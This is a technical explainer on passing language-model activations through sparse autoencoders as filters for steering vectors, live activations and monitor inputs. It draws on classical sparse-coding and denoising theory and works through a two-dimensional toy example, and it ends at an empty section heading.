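# Filtering Model Activations Through a Sparse Autoencoder Before Steering or Monitoring

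## What it means to pass an activation through a learned dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called the dictionary. Researchers first trained SAEs on language models to find out what those models represent. Some have since used SAEs as filters. They pass a vector through the SAE, keep the parts of the sum they want, and discard the rest as noise, which is safe only if the rest is in fact noise. The vector may be the model's live internal state, a planned edit to that state, or the input to a monitor.

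### Activations, steering vectors and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector of numbers per token, called the activation and written x. Most work on filtering takes activations from the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), which presents a large public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. Any single layer contributes only a small fraction of the stream, so a large error in one layer's output may matter little, while an error of the same relative size in the stream itself does real damage.

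Steering adds a vector to the activation while the model runs, changing x to x + αv, where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. The most common way to compute v is to take the difference in means. For example, *Enhancing LLM Steering Through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds a sycophancy vector by pairing each question once with the sycophantic answer and once with the opposite answer, recording the activations, and subtracting one set's average from the other's.

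A linear probe is a small classifier that uses the same activations that steering modifies. It multiplies the activation by a learned weight vector and adds a constant to produce a score for some property, such as whether a statement is true. A monitor can run a probe on every token with little compute. The usual worry is that the probe may be unreliable on out-of-distribution data, meaning data that differ in kind from its training data. A probe's weight vector can also serve as a steering vector, so both tools can be skewed by accidental patterns in a small dataset.

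### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation of n numbers into a code z of M numbers, with M much larger than n and nearly all entries zero. The decoder turns the code back into an activation:

z = σ(Wx + a)

x̂ = Dz + b

W and D are learned matrices, a and b are learned constant vectors, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each entry of the code belongs to one latent, and the matching column of D is that latent's decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training minimizes a loss of the form

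‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

in which the first term is the squared reconstruction error, S measures how far the code is from sparse, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two. What remains is the unexplained residual, e = x − x̂ (nothing to do with the residual stream, despite the name). By definition x = x̂ + e exactly. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) relies on this identity to splice SAEs into a running model without changing its output: as long as somebody adds e back, the decomposition loses nothing.

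The function σ makes the code sparse, and three versions of it are in wide use:

- ReLU sets negative entries to zero and leaves positive ones alone. The early SAEs combined it with an L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' strengths.
- TopK keeps the k largest entries and zeroes the others. It needs no penalty, since k fixes the sparsity directly.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own positive threshold θ. An entry above θ passes unchanged, and an entry below θ becomes zero. The penalty that goes with it counts the active latents.

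These differences affect a filter's output. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out that the L1 penalty pushes every positive strength toward zero, so the reconstruction is systematically too weak. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, describe a related problem. When a feature is absent, the encoder's raw score for it is low but not always negative, and ReLU lets the small positive scores through. Lowering the encoder's bias removes these false positives, but it also subtracts the same amount from every genuine detection. A threshold or a TopK rule separates the decision about which latents are active from the estimate of how strong they are.

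Two numbers describe how an SAE performs. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. The cross-entropy increase is how much worse the model predicts the next token when x̂ replaces x in the forward pass. This increase can be large even when the squared error is small, because the error may lie along a direction that the model depends on.

### Why anyone expected one latent to mean one thing

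Individual neurons proved hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron in a small model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) sets out the two parts of the leading explanation. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents each concept as a direction in activation space. Under superposition, those directions are nearly but not exactly perpendicular, so the model can represent many more concepts than it has neurons, and each neuron helps represent many of them.

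If that is right, and if only a few concepts are present on any one token, then an activation is the sum of a few entries from a long list. A network that has to rebuild activations from a few entries should do best by finding that list. Early results were encouraging. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* reports decomposing a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used automated scoring and found SAE directions more interpretable than those from alternative methods.

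An SAE's loss function does not measure whether its latents are meaningful. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with only one latent active at a time could reconstruct everything perfectly if its directions densely covered the space, but its latents would explain nothing. Milder versions of this problem occur in practice. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that a broad latent such as "math" tends to split into "algebra" and "geometry" as the dictionary grows, and that this splitting is not robust. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, a theoretical analysis by Cui and colleagues, concludes that SAEs generally fail to fully recover the true single-concept features unless those features are extremely sparse. Some concepts may not be single directions; Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*,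 cite circular representations that need two dimensions. Lieberum and colleagues use the neutral word "latent" for what the SAE learns and distinguish it from the conceptual features that the model is supposed to contain.

### From decomposition to filter

A dictionary filter computes the code, picks a set K of latents to keep, and decodes only those:

x′ = b + the sum, over the latents i in K, of zᵢdᵢ

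where dᵢ is latent i's decoder direction. Unwanted content can leave by two routes. It may occupy latents of its own, which the user identifies and drops. Or it may be too irregular for the dictionary to express, in which case it lands in e, and the plain reconstruction with every latent kept is already a filter.

Wang and colleagues filter a steering vector by its latents. They have a language model read a text description of each latent that contributes to the vector and judge whether it is relevant to the task, then subtract the irrelevant ones. A baseline in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), a work on steering robot-control models, uses statistics instead. It keeps the latents that pass tests of rarity and activity, and decodes the average difference over those latents into a steering vector. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved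 Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) multiply the latents that best separate positive from negative examples by a factor of 10 to 100 and leave the others unchanged. They add e back before computing the vector, so even methods described as denoising do not all treat e as noise.

We assume that a latent's label describes everything the latent carries when we drop it, and if we drop e, we assume that the dictionary can represent everything worth keeping and that the encoder found it. The assumption about e is easier to check on paper than in a model with thousands of dimensions.

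### An example in two dimensions

For example, a dictionary might contain three directions in the plane: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). All have length 1, and C overlaps with both of the others. If the encoder only takes dot products, with no constant terms, the activation x = (3, 0.5) has raw scores of 3 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 2.2 for C.

With one active latent, TopK keeps A at strength 3, so the reconstruction is (3, 0) and e is (0, 0.5). The filter has removed the weak vertical component entirely. This is the intended result if that component was noise, but the filter would also remove it if it was a faint trace of something important. The squared-error loss would penalize both omissions equally because it depends only on the size of what is missing.

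With two active latents, TopK keeps A at 3 and C at 2.2 because C scores higher than B, even though A and B together would give x exactly. The reconstruction is 3 × (1, 0) + 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.32, 1.76), and the squared error rises from 0.25 to 3.33. C scored high mostly because it overlaps with A, so the reconstruction includes the shared part twice. The residual, (−1.32, −1.26), is now the correction for the encoder's error, not a leftover component of x. A user who discards it as noise leaves that error in the activation.

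The error here comes from the encoder, since the dictionary could reproduce x exactly even with the badly chosen pair A and C, at strengths 2.625 and 0.625. The encoder misses those strengths because it scores each latent without regard to the others. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the same criticism of real SAEs, whose encoders are one linear step followed by a sparsity rule. Drawing on older work in sparse coding, it argues that such encoders are too weak to find the right code even when the dictionary is fixed. It proposes running the encoder several times (five in its experiments), feeding the previous code back in so that active latents can adjust one another's scores.

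A trained SAE errs less than this toy does with two latents. The toy's encoder has to use the decoder directions as they stand. Gao and colleagues and Lieberum and colleagues both start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, which is the toy's arrangement, but training then changes the two separately, and the encoder can learn to discount overlap. The toy's error with two latents is 36 percent of the squared length of x. The error law that Gao and colleagues fitted to SAEs on GPT-4 gives about 23 percent for 16 million latents with 128 active, relative to always guessing the average activation. The yardsticks differ a little, so the comparison is rough. (The one-latent toy, at under 3 percent, beats both, but only because x happens to lie almost along A.)

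### Why the map is not a projection

An SAE is not guaranteed to be a projection in the mathematical sense, although people often speak of "projecting" a vector through one, as Wang and colleagues do when they describe earlier denoising methods. A mathematical projection is idempotent, meaning that applying it a second time changes nothing: P(P(x)) = P(x). The toy SAE does not have this property. Feeding its two-latent output (4.32, 1.76) back in gives scores of 4.32 for A, 1.76 for B and 4.0 for C. TopK again keeps A and C, and the result is (6.72, 3.2). Each further pass moves the output farther from the origin.

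Repeated passes can keep changing an activation even when the dictionary's latents don't overlap. For example, a single latent with a ReLU and a constant of −1 turns an input of strength 3 into 2, and the next pass turns that into 1.

Adriaens, Bainier and colleagues (2026), in *Neuromodulated Constrained Autoencoders for Context-Dependent Manifold Learning*, work on ordinary autoencoders for physical systems and give a sufficient condition for idempotence, which is that encoding a decoded code returns the same code. They build this into the architecture by requiring the encoder matrix times the decoder matrix to equal the identity. An SAE cannot meet that requirement. Its product WD is an M × M matrix that passes through only n dimensions, so its rank is at most n, while the identity has rank M. Idempotence may still hold on some codes because of the sparsity rule, for instance where the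 active directions are perpendicular and a threshold keeps the other latents at zero, but the usual training loss does not include a second pass. In simulations of a pendulum and of a chaotic system, Adriaens and colleagues measured a change on repeated passes of about 0.00001 for constrained autoencoders and about 0.1 for unconstrained ones, some of which diverged on the chaotic system. These were not SAEs, so the sizes do not carry over. For SAEs, *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* identifies unstable encoder–decoder dynamics as a source of error in the latents that remains even when the dictionary is correct and the reconstruction is exact, and proposes adding a self-consistency term to the training loss.

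*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the sparsity rule inside the encoder is itself a projection, or is built from one. ReLU moves the raw scores to the nearest vector with no negative entries, and TopK moves them to the nearest such vector with at most k nonzero entries. JumpReLU combines a ReLU with a projection onto zeros and ones. Distance here is measured in the space of scores, not the space of activations. In the toy example, (3, 0, 2.2) is the closest code with at most two nonzero entries to the scores (3, 0.5, 2.2), but it decodes to a poor copy of x.

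In the framework of Hindupur and colleagues, a ReLU or JumpReLU latent responds on one side of a flat boundary, so these SAEs suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate. TopK SAEs suit concepts that differ in angle and all need the same number of latents. In tests on synthetic clusters and real activations, Hindupur and colleagues found that SAEs systematically missed concepts that didn't fit their assumptions. A TopK filter and a JumpReLU filter on the same layer of the same model may therefore discard different information.

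Because passing an activation through an SAE is not idempotent, a latent that has been filtered out can reappear when the same SAE encodes the result. In the toy example with A and C active, suppose C is the unwanted latent. Dropping it leaves (3, 0). When the SAE encodes (3, 0), C scores 1.8, which is high enough to make it active again, because A's direction overlaps with the direction the encoder uses to detect C. A downstream monitor using the same SAE would therefore report a latent that the filter had deleted.

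## What signal processing says about when a dictionary removes noise

Researchers who call the discarded part of an activation "noise" take the word and much of the method from signal processing. Engineers have used sparse dictionaries to clean up photographs and recordings since the 1990s, and they have theorems about when this works. The theorems assume that a clean signal exists and that something has corrupted it. This assumption is easier to accept for a grainy photograph than for an activation.

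### The classical problem

An observer records a vector y of n numbers and wants to recover the signal s inside it:

y = s + w

Noise removal relies on two assumptions. The first is that the signal is sparse, meaning that only a few of its coefficients are nonzero in some known set of n perpendicular directions. The second is that the noise w is white, meaning that it adds an independent random amount to each coefficient, with the same standard deviation σ, regardless of the signal. White Gaussian noise has the same distribution in any set of perpendicular directions, so a change of directions can concentrate the signal in a few large coefficients while the noise stays spread evenly over all of them.

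For example, suppose n = 1,024, σ = 1, and the signal has ten coefficients of 10 and zeros elsewhere. The signal's squared length is 1,000 and the noise's is about 1,024, so noise makes up about half of y's squared length. The coefficients are still easy to sort, because ten of them lie near 10 and the rest lie near 0. A coefficient of 1.5, for instance, is almost certainly noise.

There are two standard ways to remove the small coefficients. Hard thresholding sets every coefficient smaller than t to zero and leaves the others alone. Soft thresholding also moves the survivors toward zero by t. David Donoho and Iain Johnstone proposed the threshold

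t = σ√(2 ln n)

which is about 3.72σ for n = 1,024. The largest of n pure-noise coefficients seldom exceeds this value. In the example, the chance that even one of the 1,014 empty coefficients gets through is a little under one in five.

Hard thresholding reduces the expected squared error in the example from about 1,024 to about 13, most of which comes from the noise left in the ten real coefficients. Soft thresholding reduces it only to about 149, because it shrinks each of those ten by 3.72. But soft thresholding's output varies smoothly with its input, while under hard thresholding a coefficient close to the threshold can jump between zero and its full value when y barely changes.

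The same arithmetic shows that the method fails when the signal's energy is spread over many coefficients. If there are 1,000 coefficients of 1 each, the threshold deletes nearly all of the signal along with the noise, and the total error is about the same as before. Thresholding also usually removes the weak components of a sparse signal, since a real coefficient of 2σ crosses the threshold only about 4 percent of the time.

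### Dictionaries with more directions than dimensions

An SAE's dictionary has many more directions than the activation has dimensions, so they cannot all be perpendicular, and infinitely many codes decode to the same vector. Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001), in *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit*, dealt with this by choosing the code α that minimizes

½‖y − Dα‖² + λ‖α‖₁

where ‖α‖₁ is the sum of the absolute strengths and D holds the dictionary's directions. They named the method basis pursuit denoising. For a dictionary of M directions they set λ to σ√(2 ln M), which is Donoho and Johnstone's threshold with the size of the dictionary in place of n. If the directions happen to be perpendicular, the problem splits into one small problem per coefficient: given an observed coefficient c, find the a that minimizes ½(c − a)² + λ|a|. For positive a the slope is a − c + λ, which reaches zero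 at a = c − λ. That is soft thresholding.

When directions overlap, basis pursuit fits them all jointly. Matching pursuit takes less computation and adds one direction at a time, choosing whichever best matches what is still unexplained. Chen and colleagues tried both on a sum of two cosines with nearly equal frequencies. Matching pursuit first chose a frequency between the two and never corrected the error, while basis pursuit found the right pair, with and without added noise.

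The choice of dictionary mattered as much as the algorithm. A dictionary of step functions worked very well on a noisy signal made of flat blocks. On a signal that was smooth apart from a cusp, it added a false staircase pattern, and a merged dictionary of wavelets and jumps worked much better. Denoising can therefore add artifacts shaped like the dictionary's directions when the signal is not sparse in that dictionary.

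The algorithm in *K-SVD* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) learns a dictionary's directions from examples, so nobody has to design them by hand. It alternates between finding sparse codes for the examples with the dictionary fixed and adjusting each direction to fit the examples that use it. Elad and Aharon (2006), in *Image Denoising Via Sparse and Redundant Representations Over Learned Dictionaries*, applied it to photographs to which they had added Gaussian noise of known σ. They cut each picture into overlapping patches of 8 × 8 pixels and used 256 directions for the 64 numbers in a patch. For each patch, orthogonal matching pursuit, which refits all the chosen strengths after every addition, added directions until the average error fell below 1.15σ. They then averaged the cleaned patches back into a picture.

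Elad and Aharon found that, at low to moderate noise, a dictionary trained on the noisy picture itself removed noise better than one trained on clean photographs. The dictionary trained on 100,000 patches from clean photographs averaged 34.45 decibels (higher is better), the same as a fixed dictionary of cosines. The one trained on the noisy picture reached 34.86, which corresponds to roughly 9 percent less squared error, and beat the 34.62 of a leading method of the time. At high noise levels, the learned dictionary lost its advantage.

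This is encouraging for SAEs, which also learn from the data they will later filter, without a clean version. But Elad and Aharon knew the noise level, σ, and the algorithm used it to determine when to stop adding directions to a patch's reconstruction. It stopped sooner when there was more noise, so the average patch used 2.96 directions at one noise level and only 1.12 at a higher one.

### A condition for finding the right directions

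A filter that selects latents by their meaning needs more than a good reconstruction, since it also needs the code to name the directions that actually made up the signal. The simplest guarantee depends on the dictionary's coherence μ, the largest absolute dot product between any two of its unit-length directions. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *Sparse Modeling of Signals and Images*, give the result for the noiseless case. If the signal uses k directions and

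k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

then basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit both recover the code exactly.

The proof for matching pursuit starts with the algorithm's first choice. Let the strongest true direction have strength a. Its score is at least a(1 − μ(k − 1)), because the other k − 1 true directions can each cancel at most μa of it. A wrong direction can score at most aμk, because each of the k true directions can add at most μa to its score. The first choice is therefore sure to be a true direction when a(1 − μ(k − 1)) > aμk, which rearranges to the condition above. The same argument applies to every later step.

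The toy dictionary with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8) has a coherence of 0.8, from the overlap of B and C. The limit is ½(1 + 1.25) = 1.125, so the guarantee covers only one active latent. Recovery can fail with two. Suppose the activation (3, 0.5) came from A at 3 and B at 0.5. Basis pursuit with a tiny λ returns A at 2.625 and C at 0.625, because those strengths add up to 3.25 instead of 3.5. The reconstruction is almost perfect, but it uses C instead of B.

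Real dictionaries have more room, though not as much as one might hope. Bruckstein and colleagues give a lower bound on coherence for M directions in n dimensions:

μ ≥ √((M − n) / (n(M − 1)))

For n = 2,048 and M = 16,384, this is about 0.021, so even with an ideally spread dictionary of that size, recovery is guaranteed for at most 24 active latents. The GPT-4 SAEs discussed earlier used 128, though in a different and much larger dictionary. A learned dictionary is also far from ideally spread. A single pair of directions with a dot product of 0.5 lowers the limit to 1.5, and such pairs are likely to appear when broad latents split.

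These are worst-case limits, so an SAE that violates them may still find the right latents most of the time, but without a guarantee. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) report in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* that the algorithms performed far better on synthetic examples than their bounds required.

Noise makes exact recovery impossible, but Donoho and colleagues proved that the error in the recovered code is at most a constant multiple of the noise level if the signal is sparse enough. For an exhaustive search for the sparsest code, the limit is again ½(1 + 1/μ), as Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten (2010) restate it in *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations*. The requirement for the L1 method is about twice as strict. Donoho and colleagues also showed that, under suitable conditions, the L1 method selects only directions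 in the true code if the noise level is deliberately overstated. They remark that scientists habitually fit sparse models to noisy data and then treat whatever terms appear as dependable. Reading labels off an SAE's active latents is much the same practice.

A guarantee that error is proportional to the noise is weak, since doing nothing would achieve something similar. Ben-Haim, Eldar and Elad (2009), in *Coherence-Based Performance Guarantees for Estimating a Sparse Vector Under Random Noise*, explain why the theory cannot do better without assuming that the noise is random. Suppose an oracle reveals which directions the signal uses, so only their strengths need to be fitted. If the noise lies within the span of those directions, the oracle's fit keeps all of it. Random noise almost never does, because it spreads over all n dimensions, and a fit in s directions picks up only a small share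 of it. For s < 1/(3μ), they bound the oracle's squared error by 1.5sσ², compared with nσ² in the original noise. In the ideally spread dictionary above, with 16 active latents, that is 24σ² instead of 2,048σ². With high probability, the squared error of practical algorithms is within a factor of a constant times ln M of the oracle's.

### How the parts of an SAE correspond

If S is the L1 penalty, the SAE's loss is the basis pursuit denoising objective with a different weight on the squared error. The shrinkage that Gao and colleagues describe in such SAEs is the effect of soft thresholding, which subtracted 3.72 from each real coefficient in the example with 1,024 coefficients. An encoder that adds a negative constant before its ReLU also applies a one-sided soft threshold directly.

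JumpReLU is closer to hard thresholding, because it does not shrink the values it keeps. TopK also resembles hard thresholding, but its threshold varies by token and falls just below the kth largest score. Ben-Haim and colleagues analyze a closely related method that keeps the s directions that correlate best with the data, then refits their strengths by least squares. A TopK SAE does not refit. In the toy example, refitting would have made the reconstruction from A and C exact.

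SAEs differ from the classical methods in where the threshold comes from. The classical methods calculate it from σ, while in an SAE training produces it, under a value of k or λ that a developer picked. With perpendicular directions and a penalty of λ for each active latent, keeping a coefficient c reduces the loss only when c² exceeds λ, so the threshold is √λ. Setting this equal to the classical threshold σ√(2 ln n) gives an implied noise level of √λ/√(2 ln n), which nobody measured. A developer who retrains the SAE with half the L0 is in effect assuming that the activations are noisier, although the model has not changed.

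### Checking what a denoiser removed

Signal processing also has a way to check a filter without a clean original. In *A non-local algorithm for image denoising*, Buades, Coll and Morel define the method noise as the difference between an image and its denoised version, u − D(u). They compute it on ordinary photographs without adding noise. A good denoiser should remove almost nothing from such a photograph, and what it removes should look like noise, with as little structure as possible.

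Buades and colleagues derived formulas for the method noise of several older filters. Gaussian blurring removes an amount proportional to the image's second derivatives, so it removes little from flat regions and a lot from edges and texture. On a standard test portrait, the method noise matched these formulas, and outlines of the sitter were visible in what the filters removed. Their own filter, which averages pixels whose surroundings look alike, left no noticeable geometric structure in the method noise. When they added noise to the portrait, their filter's output had a mean squared error of 68, compared with 110 to 129 for the others. They caution that nobody can compute this error in a real application, because it requires the true image, and that a small error does not guarantee a good picture.

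For an SAE that keeps every latent, the method noise is the unexplained residual e. If a filter also drops latents, the method noise includes their contributions too. The check therefore carries over without any new theory, and Engels, Smith and Tegmark did find structure in SAE residuals. But researchers can't see structure in a residual by eye, as they can in an image. They have to decide which kinds of structure to test for, and a residual that passes those tests may still contain a kind that nobody tested for.

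The size of the removed part gives a second check on whether it is noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each of n coordinates, the removed part should have a squared length of about nσ². For an 8 × 8 patch with σ = 20, that is 64 × 400 = 25,600. A filter that removes much more than this has also removed some of the signal, and one that removes much less has left some of the noise.

There is no known value of σ to use for activations. Repeated photographs of the same scene differ slightly, and a camera's noise level can be estimated from those differences. A language model given the same tokens computes the same activation, apart from tiny rounding differences. Activations do vary between prompts, but that variation comes from the prompts' content. So when an SAE fails to explain 23 percent of the variation in a model's activations, there is no expected figure to compare with the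 23 percent. A researcher could add artificial noise of known σ to an activation and measure how much of it the SAE removes, but this would not show that e, on an ordinary activation, consists of anything similar.

### Four things that "noise" can mean in a model

The activation itself has no σ, but researchers also call other quantities "noise", and the classical theory fits some of them much better.

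Signal-processing theory on denoising best fits sampling error in an estimated direction. A difference in means computed from N pairs of examples differs from the value that unlimited examples would give, and that value is the clean target. The error is random, shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and can be estimated by resampling the examples. It is not white, because activations vary much more along some directions than others, but a separate threshold for each latent can allow for that. One could encode every example, take each latent's mean difference between the two sets, and keep the latent only if the difference exceeds √(2 ln M) of its own standard errors, where M is the number of latents. For 16,384 latents, the threshold is about 4.4 standard errors. This would not remove a systematic flaw in the data. If the sycophantic answers in a dataset are always longer than the others, the length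 difference will pass any such threshold, and more examples of the same kind will make it pass by a wider margin.

Interference between overlapping features is a partial fit. When a probe or an encoder scores an activation against latent i's direction, it gets

zᵢ + the sum, over the other active latents j, of zⱼ(dᵢ · dⱼ)

With 100 other latents active at strength 1 and pointing in random directions in 2,048 dimensions, their summed interference has a standard deviation of about 0.22. This interference depends entirely on which other latents are active, which violates the assumption that noise is independent of the signal, though it looks like noise and a threshold will screen out most of it. It arises only when something reads the activation with a dot product. The activation itself is still the exact sum of its features, so there is nothing in it to clean. A method that solves for all the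 strengths together can in principle subtract the interference completely, which no method can do with random noise. A threshold alone can go wrong, as it did in the toy example when C pushed out B.

Steering creates a different kind of "noise", the displacement caused by the edit. Adding αv can move an activation to a place where the model's activations do not normally lie, and a filter might bring it back. (Some researchers use diffusion models, which learn to undo added noise, for the same purpose.) The user chooses the size of this displacement, so it is known exactly. But the displacement is not random. It always points the same way, and if the steering vector works well, it lies largely along directions that the dictionary represents. This resembles the case in which Ben-Haim and colleagues found that even an oracle cannot guarantee any denoising. The filter also cannot separate the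 part of the displacement that produces the desired behavior from the part that does damage, since both came from the same vector.

The classical theory helps least with content that is real but irrelevant to the task. An activation from a sycophantic answer about a rental contract, written in French, may have strong latents for French, contract law and position in the sentence. Someone building a sycophancy filter may well call these noise because they have little to do with sycophancy, but they are signal by the classical definition. Their coefficients are large and sparse and the dictionary represents them well, so every thresholding rule keeps them. Removing them requires judging what each latent means, and neither σ nor coherence helps with that.

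Classical denoising assumes that the noise w is useless for every purpose, so deleting more of it is always an improvement. But a language model's later layers may use anything in the activation x. If a filter drops the French latents from the live activation, those layers may lose the information about which language to write in, even if French was irrelevant to the filter's designer. Dropping the unexplained residual carries the same risk, because later layers read it too. A monitor that filters its own copy of the activation carries less of this risk. It can drop the French latents without affecting its result if the language has no bearing on the property it is meant to detect.

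## Where to place the filter and what to do with the unexplained residual

Anyone who builds a dictionary filter has to choose where to put it and whether to add the unexplained residual e back at the end.

### Three places for a filter

One option is to apply the filter while building a steering vector. A developer can filter each example's activation and then take the difference in means, or take the difference first and filter the resulting vector. The two orders generally give different results because the encoder is not linear. A difference in means may also require negative strengths, for instance when a latent is weaker on sycophantic answers than on others, but the usual encoders output only zeros and positive numbers.

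A mistake in the vector affects every token the developer steers. Steering is weaker if the filter removed a useful component, and if it left in an accidental one, such as answer length, every steered answer drifts toward that length. But the developer adds αv to the model's full activation x, so the filter removes nothing from x itself. The developer can also test the vector before using it and set α to zero if it has unwanted effects.

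Filtering the live activation is riskier. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) edited the activations of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet at every token position. If a filter at one layer is applied this way, later layers have no access to that layer's unfiltered activations, even through attention to earlier tokens. An error can change the next word, which the model then takes as input, so errors can compound. They also vary from token to token, so they are harder to check in advance than a fixed vector.

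The third place is the input of a monitor or other classifier. For example, a classifier meant to tell doctors from nurses may rely on the gender of the person in the text. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a method called SHIFT, in which a person looks through the relevant latents and removes those that respond to irrelevant cues, such as feminine pronouns. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) uses this method to test SAEs, scoring each by how much the classifier's accuracy on the intended attribute rises after the removal.

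Filtering only the monitor's copy of the activations doesn't change the model's output, so the errors are false alarms and missed detections. A false alarm wastes a reviewer's time, but the reviewer finds out about it, whereas a missed detection may leave no trace. A second linear probe takes very little compute, though, so a developer can score the raw activation alongside the filtered one and look at the cases where the two scores disagree.

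### Four rules for the output

Let K be the latents to keep and J the latents to drop. Write c(K) for the sum of zᵢdᵢ over the latents in K, and c(J) for the same sum over J. The original activation is then

x = b + c(K) + c(J) + e

and most filters follow one of four rules:

- Full replacement uses the whole reconstruction: x′ = b + c(K) + c(J).
- Selective decoding uses only the chosen latents: x′ = b + c(K).
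- Subtraction uses the chosen latents and adds the residual back: x′ = b + c(K) + e.
- Editing changes some strengths from zᵢ to new values yᵢ and adds the residual back: x′ = b + (the sum of yᵢdᵢ over all latents) + e.

The name "subtraction" comes from comparing its formula with the one for x. The two differ only in c(J), so

x′ = x − c(J)

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) defines the filtered activation as the original activation minus the contributions of the selected latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) encodes the activation, sets the selected latents to zero, decodes, and adds back the original reconstruction error. The two methods give the same output, apart from rounding.

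Editing simplifies in the same way. Taking x away from x′ cancels b and e and leaves

x′ = x + the sum of (yᵢ − zᵢ)dᵢ

so an edit adds a combination of decoder directions to the original activation. Subtraction is the special case in which yᵢ is zero for every latent in J.

Both formulas leave e, the part of the activation the dictionary doesn't reconstruct, unchanged. Even if the user drops every latent, the output is b + e.

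Templeton and colleagues edited by clamping, which means fixing one latent at a chosen value. When they clamped a Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its highest observed strength, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. By the formula above, clamping latent f to y adds (y − z_f)d_f, so the edit is smaller on tokens where the latent is already strong. The steering formula in *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) adds the same vector, αd_f, at every token, which doesn't require running the encoder. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, compared the two and found clamping worse on average.

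### The four rules on the two-dimensional example

In the opening section's example, x = (3, 0.5) and the dictionary contains A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). With one active latent, the code is A at 3 and the residual e is (0, 0.5). With two, the code is A at 3 and C at 2.2, and e is (−1.32, −1.26). Suppose the user wants to keep only A or, for the editing rule, to double A and leave the rest unchanged.

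| Rule | One active latent | Two active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | (3, 0) | (4.32, 1.76) |
| Selective decoding (keep A) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Subtraction (keep A) | (3, 0.5) | (1.68, −1.26) |
| Editing (double A) | (6, 0.5) | (6, 0.5) |

Editing gives the same result in both columns because it adds 3A to x no matter how poor the reconstruction is. When only one latent is active, subtraction returns x unchanged because there is nothing to drop.

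Subtraction does badly when two latents are active because e contains the correction for the encoder's overestimate of C. Dropping C removes the overestimate but leaves the correction, so the output is 2.2 units from x. Selective decoding discards e, and its output is only 0.5 units from x.

The opposite error occurs when an SAE underestimates a latent's strength, as SAEs trained with an L1 penalty tend to do. If the true strength is 3 and the SAE estimates 2, subtraction removes 2 units and leaves 1 in e, so adding e back restores part of what the user meant to drop. Subtraction removes exactly the right amount of a feature only if the encoder measured its strength correctly.

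### What the rules do to a difference in means

Suppose a developer applies subtraction to every example and then computes a steering vector. Write Δzᵢ for latent i's average strength on the positive examples minus its average on the negative ones, and Δe for the same difference in the residuals. The constant b cancels, leaving

v = (the sum of Δzᵢdᵢ over the latents in K) + Δe

The unfiltered difference in means has the same form but sums over all the latents, so the filter removes only the dropped latents' differences.

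For example, suppose every positive example has the activation (3, 0.5), every negative one has (1, −0.5), and the toy SAE uses one active latent. The SAE activates latent A at 3 for the positives and at 1 for the negatives, leaving residuals e of (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5). Keeping A and adding e back gives v = (2, 1), the same as the unfiltered vector. Selective decoding gives (2, 0).

The first version of the method by Zhao and colleagues follows the subtraction rule, so it leaves all of Δe in the vector even though it is meant to remove noise. It ranks latents by the absolute size of Δzᵢ, keeps the top k and sets the others to zero. This drops the latents whose strengths differed least between the two sets. On Llama-3.1-8B, k ranged from 1,000 to 10,000 out of 131,072 latents, so the removed part is a sum of many small terms. That sum may still be large, but the ranking does not ensure it.

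The later version multiplies the selected latents by 10 or more, which weakens the residual relative to them. With a factor of 10, the vector is ten times the selected part plus the rest at its original size, so after rescaling, Δe has a tenth of its previous weight relative to the selected part.

Other methods build the steering vector without the residual e. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) computes the difference in means on the latents instead of the raw activations, and *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) decodes a small set of chosen latents to build the vector. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, only add to and subtract from the ordinary difference in means, so their vector still contains Δe.

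Whether to keep Δe depends on why it is not zero. Sampling error shrinks as the number of examples grows, but a difference that remains may be part of the concept or an incidental feature of the dataset. The SAE cannot distinguish between the two because it has no labels for e. A developer can steer with the latent part and Δe separately and compare the results, which takes two runs instead of one.

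### Whether to add the residual back

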